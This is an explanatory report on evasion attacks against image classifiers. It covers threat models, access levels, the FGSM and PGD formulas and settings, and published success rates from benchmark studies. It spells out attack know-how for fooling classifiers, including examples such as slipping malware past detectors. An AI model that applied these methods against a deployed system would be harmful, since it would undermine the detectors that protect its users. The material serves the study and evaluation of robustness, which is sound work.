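# Single-step, iterative and gradient-free evasion attacks on classifiers: what each requires and how defences respond

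## What is an evasion attack, and what access can an attacker have?

An evasion attack tries to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer by changing its input, without changing the classifier itself. If the attack succeeds, the changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a photograph of a cat with faint noise added may still look like a cat to a person, while the classifier labels it "dog". Tampering with a classifier's training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

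The idea of evasion attacks is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces it to work from 1988 and to 2004 studies of the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found that following gradients was an effective way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks.

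Most attacks since then fall into three families. A single-step attack, of which the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the standard example, computes one gradient and takes one step. An iterative attack, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard example, recomputes the gradient after each of many steps. A gradient-free attack uses only the classifier's answers to queries, each of which is one input the attacker submits.

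### Classifier, loss and input gradient

In the notation of *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), a classifier is a function F that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one score for each class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The predicted class, C(x), is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers and F(x) is a list of ten.

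A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. If a classifier scores a cat picture 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If a small change to the picture moves the scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss rises to about 0.92 and the label changes to dog. A higher loss usually makes a wrong label more likely, but not always. A cat score of 0.45 gives the correct label when the other scores are 0.30 and 0.25, while a cat score of 0.46 gives the wrong one when the dog score is 0.47. Attackers still use the loss because it varies smoothly with the input and the label does not.

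The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 entries, and a positive entry means that slightly raising the corresponding value will raise the loss. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the parameters so that the loss on fixed inputs falls.

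### Goals and budgets

Any statement about an attack assumes a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it picks the wrong class the attacker chose in advance. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) requires the new prediction to differ from the true label, whereas *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) requires it to differ from the classifier's earlier prediction. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier classified the original input correctly. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack is never easier. In some applications, only one direction of error matters. Carlini and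 colleagues note that people who defend a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

Capability mostly means how far the attacker may move the input. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change, and a norm says how to measure that size. Two norms dominate work on images:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

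Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which experiments rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change all 3,072 values at once.

An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image. Dong and colleagues set it at 1.0 for CIFAR-10, which allows a change of about 4.6 levels per value if spread evenly. The attacker could instead change a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 255, which is some 32 times what the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. Conversely, moving every value by 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and exceeds the ℓ2 budget. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a result under one norm does not convert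 into a result under the other.

Some attacks fix the budget ε and search within it for the input with the highest loss. Others set no limit and search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues point out that either problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so every practical attack is an approximation. When an attack fails, an adversarial example may therefore still exist within the budget.

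Norm limits suit images better than most other inputs. An attacker who alters a malicious program can make large changes, as long as the program still does its malicious work. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum standard, arguing that a classifier that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

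### Levels of access

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers into three groups by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about it, though they may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge; they might know the classifier's structure but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. For evasion, the taxonomy divides black-box attacks by whether a query returns confidence scores or only the final label, and it covers attacks transferred from another model under a separate heading.

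To compare the three families, this report divides access into four levels according to what the attacker can compute. These levels do not match NIST's terms exactly. An attacker who has the parameters but has never seen the training data is gray-box by NIST's definition, but this report classifies that access as white-box because the attacker can compute every input gradient.

**White-box access.** The attacker can run the classifier privately, as often as computing power allows. One forward pass gives the scores and the loss, and one backward pass gives the full, exact input gradient. Few real attackers have this much access. The main reason to study it, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

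With **score access**, the attacker submits inputs and sees a score for each class. The attacker can calculate the loss at any chosen input from these scores, but has to estimate the gradient. To estimate one entry of the gradient, the attacker raises one input value slightly, queries again, and divides the change in the loss by the change in the value. Estimating the full gradient one entry at a time takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 268,000 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, which is why a lot of research on these attacks is about reducing the number of queries.

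With **label-only access**, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Most small changes to an input leave the label unchanged, so comparing two nearby inputs usually reveals nothing unless they are close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that such attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These general figures do not contradict each other, because they are not based on a common model or budget, but for the same reason they are of limited use.

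An attacker with **no access** cannot query the target before the real attempt. They have to attack a surrogate, a model they do hold, and hope that the result transfers to the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone writing malware to get past a victim's detector without being able to test it against that detector first. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting strictly, with full access to the surrogate and zero queries to the target.

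Real services often fall between these levels. Many return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks in this setting, with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. They adapted a strong score-based attack, but it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. Extra information cannot itself hurt, since the attacker can ignore it, but attacks for some levels of access are much better developed than for others.

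| Family | White-box access | Score access | Label-only access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (FGSM) | One gradient computation on the target | Only through a surrogate | Only through a surrogate | Only through a surrogate |
| Iterative (PGD) | One gradient computation per step | Only through a surrogate | Only through a surrogate | Only through a surrogate |
| Gradient-free | Possible, but leaves the exact gradient unused | Searches with the scores | Searches with labels alone, usually at a higher cost in queries | Impossible, since there are no answers to use |

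### Two questions inside the family names

The names of the three families describe two separate properties of an attack. "Single-step" and "iterative" refer to how many times the attacker moves the input, while "gradient-free" refers to how the attacker finds the direction to move it in.

FGSM and PGD both use the exact input gradient to choose a direction, but they differ in the number of steps they take. Gradient-free attacks get the direction from another source, and nearly all of them also take many steps, so the term "iterative" does not distinguish PGD from them. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, needs only labels and repeats a cycle of three operations, one of which estimates the direction of a gradient from the labels of many nearby points. A reader could fairly call it iterative, gradient-based or gradient-free.

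Papers differ on what "gradient-free" means. Carlini and colleagues use it broadly, for attacks that never receive a gradient from the model, including several that estimate one from scores. Suya and colleagues use it narrowly and put attacks that estimate gradients in a separate class. Their survey gives a reason for this distinction, since gradient estimation does better at finding very small changes that fool neural networks, while methods that don't estimate gradients, such as random search, tend to do better within a fixed budget. From here on, this report uses the broad sense because it groups attacks by the access they need. An attacker with only query access can run any attack in the broad class but cannot run FGSM or PGD on the target.

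### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise most experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified within the budget, but papers differ on which inputs they include. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the classifier originally got right, because the others are already misclassified. For targeted attacks, they count all inputs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts all inputs for untargeted attacks too, so that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%.

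The difference is small when a classifier is accurate. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that Dong and colleagues tested classifies 92.6% of clean images correctly, and 21.6% under FGSM at ε = 8/255. If the attack corrects none of the existing mistakes, it succeeds on 71.0 of the 92.6 percentage points that were correct, a success rate of 77%. Counting errors over all images gives 78%.

Other mismatches can reverse the result of a comparison. Dong and colleagues ran the same untargeted attacks, in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, on this classifier and on one trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Their iterative attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but has no random starting point. Their gradient-free attacks included NES, which estimates gradients from scores and could use up to 20,000 queries. The success rates below are derived from their accuracy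 figures using the calculation just given.

| Attack | Undefended: robust accuracy | Undefended: success rate | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (single-step) | 21.6% | 77% | 56.0% | 36% |
| BIM (iterative) | 0.0% | 100% | 48.3% | 45% |
| NES (gradient-free) | 0.0% | 100% | 65.5% | 25% |

Comparing success rates measured on different classifiers can make the weaker attack look stronger. In the table, the iterative attack, BIM, is stronger than the single-step attack on both classifiers. But if one paper reported only the single-step attack's 77% on the classifier without adversarial training, and another reported only BIM's 45% on the adversarially trained one, the single-step attack would look stronger. NES, at 100% on the first classifier, would likewise look more than twice as good as BIM at 45%, although its success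 rate on the adversarially trained classifier is only 25%.

An attack's success depends on its budget, ε, as much as on the model. For the undefended classifier, BIM needed a median change of 0.002, about half of one brightness level, so 8/255 is far more than enough. For the adversarially trained one, the median was 0.030, just under 8/255, and a slightly smaller budget would have left most images correctly classified. The ranking of defences can also depend on ε. Dong and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training and found that the one with higher accuracy at a budget of 0.05 had lower accuracy at 0.15. They and Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for curves of success against budget rather than results at a single budget.

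*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) separates the remaining factors, which are the norm, the goal and the query limit. It tests each attack in four settings, targeted and untargeted under each of the two norms. For query-based attacks, it also reports the average and median number of queries alongside the success rate, because an attack that reaches 90% success after 500 queries is a very different threat from one that needs 50,000.

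For white-box attacks, the corresponding limit is on computation. Cinà and colleagues capped each attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes per input and scored it by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks together. The original code for one well-known iterative attack scored 91% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. By default, the library started the search five times from random points instead of once, and the extra starts used up the passes before the attack had tried smaller perturbation budgets.

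## How does a single-step gradient attack work, and how often does it succeed?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses one gradient to estimate which small change to the input will raise the loss most, then makes that change in a single step of the maximum allowed size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it as a faster replacement for L-BFGS, a numerical search used in earlier work. They also offered its success as evidence for the theory that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions.

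### Deriving the step

Write J(x, y) for the loss at input x with correct label y, g for the input gradient at x, and δ for the change the attacker adds. If the change is small, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of it:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every input value gives the FGSM formula:

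x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

For an input with three values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.03, FGSM adds (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), for a predicted rise in loss of 0.0186. The second value moves as far as the first, although the loss is 25 times less sensitive to it. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so moving the second value this far doesn't increase the size of the perturbation. Under the ℓ2 norm it does, so the best step there follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call that version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

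For images, the attacker finally cuts off any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 255.

### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using a single score s = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its loss, log(1 + exp(−y·s)), rises whenever y·s falls, so the most damaging change to the input is the one that lowers y·s most. Because s is linear in the input, that change is −ε·y·sign(w). FGSM produces the same change because the gradient of the loss is a positive number times −y·w. The loss is curved, so a linear approximation gives the wrong size for the increase, but FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, which are correct.

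No attack with the same budget can do better than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before pixel values are clipped to that scale, FGSM adds the same pattern of changes to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7.

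The guarantee already fails with more than two classes, because the loss gradient combines the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on the current scores. The gradient therefore changes as the input changes. In a deep network, the gradient of each score changes too.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how rough the approximation is on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. On average over 1,000 test images, one step reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations averaged 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random perturbations of a 299 × 299 colour image typically have a similarity of about 0.002, so the single step is much closer to the iterative attack's direction than a random guess would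 be, but still nearly perpendicular to it.

### Why tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score with 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, changing one input value moves the score by only 0.0003. FGSM chooses the signs so that all 3,072 changes push the score the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker tosses a coin for each sign instead, most of the changes cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is

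√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both altered images differ from the original by exactly 8 levels in every colour value. Suppose the original score was 0.5 in favour of the correct class, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 62%. FGSM lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, which flips the label. Random signs typically change the probability by less than half a percentage point, and flipping the label would take a change of about 29 standard deviations.

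The aligned change is about 55 times the random one, or the square root of 3,072. In general, n weights of size m give an aligned change of εmn and a random change of about εm√n, so the ratio is about √n. The ratio is somewhat smaller when the weights differ in size. For weights drawn from a bell curve, it is about 0.8√n, or 44 in this example.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that the damage normally grows with the square root of the number of inputs, n. This corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the εmn formula, that it can grow in proportion to n. Designers normally start a network with smaller weights when each unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer, and a typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 3,072 inputs to the 268,203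 of a 299 × 299 colour image would therefore raise the 0.96 to about 9, rather than to 84. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for a wide class of untrained networks, and found in experiments that it persists after training unless strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps gradients small) suppresses it.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for two-layer networks with random weights. With high probability, one step along the gradient, roughly √n times shorter than the input, flips the sign of the output. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it shows that one step can be enough when the function is not linear.

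Two experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues also fit the linear account. They trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%, close to the 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise. Random noise is rarely aligned with the gradient, so training on it did little to protect the network against changes that are aligned. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

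It is less clear how far the linear account extends to large trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracked its vulnerability, and took this as a sign that the linear term dominates in practice. The 19% figure for Inception v3 seems to count against that interpretation, but it is compatible with the correlation, since gradient size may indicate which networks are vulnerable even when a single step does only a small part of the possible damage.

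### What the attacker needs

FGSM requires white-box access to the model that supplies the gradient, and the only setting to choose is ε. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The attacker runs both privately, without querying a deployed system.

The formula also needs a label. An attacker can usually find the true label by looking at the image, or use the class the model predicts, which matches the true label whenever the model is right. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends using the predicted label in evaluations, because a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognise the true label from the pattern of the perturbation.

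FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. To find a smaller change, the attacker can keep the direction and test several step lengths, each of which takes one forward pass. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) searched along the line in small, even increments. They avoided the faster method of repeatedly halving the interval because an image can be adversarial at one distance, harmless further out, and adversarial again beyond that.

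### Aiming at a chosen class

To aim for a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss as if that class were correct, and steps so as to lower it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of J(x, target class))

Kurakin and colleagues often targeted the class that the model scored lowest. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so targeting it might make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

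A single-step attack seldom makes a classifier predict the class the attacker has chosen. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) assigned each image a random target class. FGSM produced that class for 21.5% of 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, and for 3 of 250 ImageNet images (1.2%) at ε = 0.05. The iterative attacks in the same test all had a 100% success rate.

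Liu and colleagues found that most targeted one-step attacks on ImageNet networks failed at any step size. They suggested that the attack moves the image along a line that passes through too few classes. For one photograph, they mapped the predictions of five networks over a plane containing the gradient direction of one of them. Across that plane, each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 classes. This evidence is limited, because it comes from one photograph and an untargeted gradient, but the explanation fits the gap between results on ten-class MNIST and on ImageNet.

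The least-likely-class step still works as an untargeted attack. Tramèr and colleagues used it at a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 random ImageNet test images and measured error rates of 69.6% for Inception v3, 60.2% for Inception v4 and 50.7% for Inception ResNet v2.

### Success on undefended models

The table below gives a selection of Goodfellow and colleagues' original results, which are now mainly of historical interest. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 result is for a convolutional maxout network, a version designed for images.

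| Model | Test set | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. The MNIST ε of 0.25 is about 64 of 255 brightness levels, or eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 ε of 0.1 does not convert directly into brightness levels because it applies to rescaled images, whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

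On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues reported that Inception v3 misclassified about 63% to 69% of images under FGSM, for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. The network misclassifies about 22% of clean images. If the attack corrects none of those mistakes, it succeeds on about 53% to 60% of the images the network had classified correctly. Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, with a budget of 16 levels, and recorded success rates of 72.3% on Inception v3, 61.0% on Inception v4, 55.3% on Inception ResNet v2 and 72.9% on ResNet-152.

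### Why a larger step barely helps

In the ImageNet result, increasing the budget sixteenfold, from 2 levels to 32, changed the error rate by only about six percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues' figures for two undefended Inception v3 models, each tested with a different attack, show the same plateau.

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the least-likely-class step |
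|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 29.5% |

The first model's accuracy falls by 36 percentage points over the first 2 levels and by only 4 more over the next 14. Under the least-likely-class step, the second model's accuracy recovers slightly between 8 and 16 levels.

A larger ε moves the input further along a line that the attack fixed at the start. The straight-line formula predicts that doubling the step will double the rise in the loss, but this holds only near the original image. Suppose a step of t levels raises the loss by 0.5t − 0.05t². At 5 levels the loss has risen by 1.25. At 10 levels the formula predicts a rise of 5, but the true rise is zero because the second half of the step has undone the first. A better change may exist elsewhere within the budget, but FGSM tries only one of the 2^n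 possible combinations of signs for an input with n values.

Measurements on real networks support this explanation. Dong, Liao and colleagues varied the budget from 1 to 40 levels on Inception v3 and found that the success rate of FGSM fell at large budgets, which they attributed to the failure of the linear assumption. Liu and colleagues moved their photograph in the opposite direction, which should make the correct class more likely, but the networks still began to misclassify it much sooner than when it moved in a random direction. Liu and colleagues explain that the gradient changes direction sharply with distance, so a step that at first helps the correct class soon stops doing so.

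In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to a perturbation budget of 32 and then fell slowly, almost to zero at 128. At 128, the perturbation destroys so much of the picture that people cannot recognise it either, so those errors are weak evidence about evasion.

The plateau may be at a different height on other networks. Liu and colleagues used the ℓ2 version of the step on five other ImageNet networks, with a typical change of about 23 levels per colour value, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 5%. They tested only 100 images, all originally classified correctly, and both the networks and the shape of the step differed from those Kurakin and colleagues used. The 63% to 69% range is therefore best read as a result for Inception v3, not a general ceiling for single-step attacks.

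### Current uses

In 2026, researchers still use FGSM as a quick baseline. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and for simple benchmarks such as MNIST, because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret, and treats PGD as the stronger reference. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists it among the standard attack-based evaluations, along with PGD and AutoAttack (a fixed collection of stronger attacks).

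*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as the main gradient-based robustness test in a task for AI agents, citing how little compute it needs, though the overall security score also has other components. FGSM can show that a classifier is weak, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because the attack tests only one point within the perturbation budget.

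Other papers now give FGSM a secondary role. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a foundation for adversarial testing but generates its main attacks with PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) uses variants of FGSM to generate training examples with little compute, then measures the robustness of the resulting models with PGD and AutoAttack.

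Reporting FGSM beside an iterative attack can also reveal a faulty experiment. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, tested several image classifiers at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Their MobileNet model's accuracy on MNIST fell as low as 10.2% under FGSM but only to 69.6% under PGD. A properly configured PGD should rarely do so much worse than a single step with the same budget, so the step size or number of steps was probably badly chosen.

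## What does an attacker gain by repeating the gradient step?

A gradient describes how the loss changes only near the point where the attacker computed it. By taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each, the attacker can adjust the direction of the perturbation as the gradient changes. On an undefended classifier, this often raises the success rate to nearly 100%, but each additional step requires another gradient computation.

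Iterative attacks are older than FGSM. Both groups that found gradient-based evasion in 2013 used repeated optimisation. Cinà and colleagues classify Biggio's group as looking for the largest error within a fixed perturbation budget, and Szegedy's group as looking for the smallest change that causes an error. FGSM followed in 2014. It needs less computation than Szegedy's method but, according to Kurakin and colleagues, usually succeeds less often.

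### A case where one long step fails

Take an input with a single value, and let δ be the change the attacker makes to it. Suppose the margin, meaning the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, is

m(δ) = 1 − 5δ + 5δ²

The attack succeeds when the margin m falls below zero, and the budget allows any δ from −1 to 1. At δ = 0 the slope of m is −5, so the attacker should increase δ. FGSM goes straight to δ = 1, where m = 1 − 5 + 5 = 1, the same as at δ = 0.

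Suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.25 instead. After the first step, m is 0.0625 and the slope is −2.5, so increasing δ still lowers m. The second step brings δ to 0.5 and m to −0.25, and the classifier is wrong. A third step would change nothing, because the slope at 0.5 is zero.

With only one input value, the attacker could also have succeeded by trying shorter FGSM steps, since any δ between about 0.28 and 0.72 works. With thousands of values, shortening the step is often not enough, because the entries of the gradient change sign at different points along the step. Iteration lets the attacker stop or reverse the change to each value separately.

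### The basic iterative method and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeats FGSM with a small step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random starting point. For an image x and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker does the following:

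1. Choose a starting point x₀. BIM starts at x itself, while PGD first adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to every value.
2. Compute the input gradient g at the current point xₜ.
3. Take a step of size α: z = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Clip each value of z to within ε of its original value, and to the valid range of colours. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation until k steps are complete.
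6. With PGD, optionally start again from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs succeeds.

"Projected" refers to the clipping, since projection replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer, and each step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs.

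An attacker has to choose the step size and the number of steps together. Kurakin and colleagues moved each colour value by 1 level per step and took 20 steps at ε = 16, so a value could reach the edge of its range in 16 steps, leaving four more. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels. A random start can place a value at one edge of its range, 16 levels from the other. Seven steps cover only 14 levels, so they cannot take the value all the way across, but 20 steps can.

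If α times k is much smaller than ε, PGD can't use most of the budget and can do worse than FGSM. This may be what happened in John and Behmanush's MobileNet test. If the step is too long, PGD can keep overshooting the lowest margin. In the worked example, steps of 0.2 take δ to 0.4, then to 0.6, then back to 0.4, and it never settles at the lowest margin.

The attacker also chooses which loss to use. When the network is very confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes tiny, and rounding errors can corrupt it. The attacker can instead use the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities, and lower the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others. The gradient of that difference doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident.

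An iterative attacker needs the same white-box access as an FGSM attacker but more computation. Taking k steps from each of R starting points requires kR backward passes and about as many forward passes. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that the usual 20 to 100 steps take about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. This is a bigger burden for a defender who runs PGD on every training batch than for an attacker with a few inputs to change.

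### One step against many on the same network

In an early comparison, Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16 levels. The error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under BIM and about 100% under an iterative version of the least-likely-class step. The network gets about 22% of images wrong without an attack, and adjusting for this as before gives success rates of about 55%, 72% and 100%.

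BIM also caused more severe errors than FGSM. It pushed the correct class out of the network's top five guesses for 76% of images, compared with 46% for FGSM. This gap of 30 percentage points is much wider than the 13-point gap in how often the two attacks fooled the network.

A larger test, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, shows how the gain depends on the budget. The figures are the accuracy of an Inception v3 network without adversarial training.

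| Budget (levels out of 255) | One step towards the least likely class | Many steps towards the least likely class | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

At 2 levels, the iterative attacks take only two or three steps and gain little or nothing over a single step. At 16 levels, they take 20 steps. The single-step attack has stopped improving by that point, but repeated steps towards the least likely class leave almost no image correctly classified.

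BIM also takes 20 steps, yet it leaves a quarter of the images correctly classified. This is not typical of the method, since BIM fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier of Dong, Fu and colleagues on every image. The choice of loss may partly explain this. BIM raises the loss for the correct class, and the gradient of that loss shrinks when the network is confident, whereas a loss aimed at an unlikely class has a strong gradient then. The experiment did not separate this effect from other possible causes.

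### What 100,000 restarts found

An iterative attack can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To test how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off.

The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist PGD. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. PGD had therefore found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss.

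Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on input gradients will find significantly better maxima than PGD. They call such attacks first-order, and they compare the idea to cryptography's usual assumption that an adversary has limited computing power. They concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but they found evidence that such points are hard to find with gradients.

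Restarts can still be useful when they reach similar losses. The table shows the accuracy under attack, at ε = 0.3, of their MNIST network trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy without an attack was 98.8%.

| Attack | Starting points | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
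| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The attack that uses the most computation takes 50 times as much as a single 40-step run and lowers accuracy by 9.5 points instead of 5.6. For an image near the decision boundary, attempts with similar losses can include both successes and failures, so 20 attempts fool the classifier on some images where one attempt fails.

On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 8 levels, accuracy on their defended network fell from 87.3% without an attack to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. They report that other settings did not lower it much further. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on logits left accuracy at 46.8% after 30 steps.

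### Searching for the smallest change

An attacker can use PGD to check whether an adversarial example exists within a chosen budget. To find the smallest successful change, an attacker could run PGD with different budgets, but several other attacks search for it directly.

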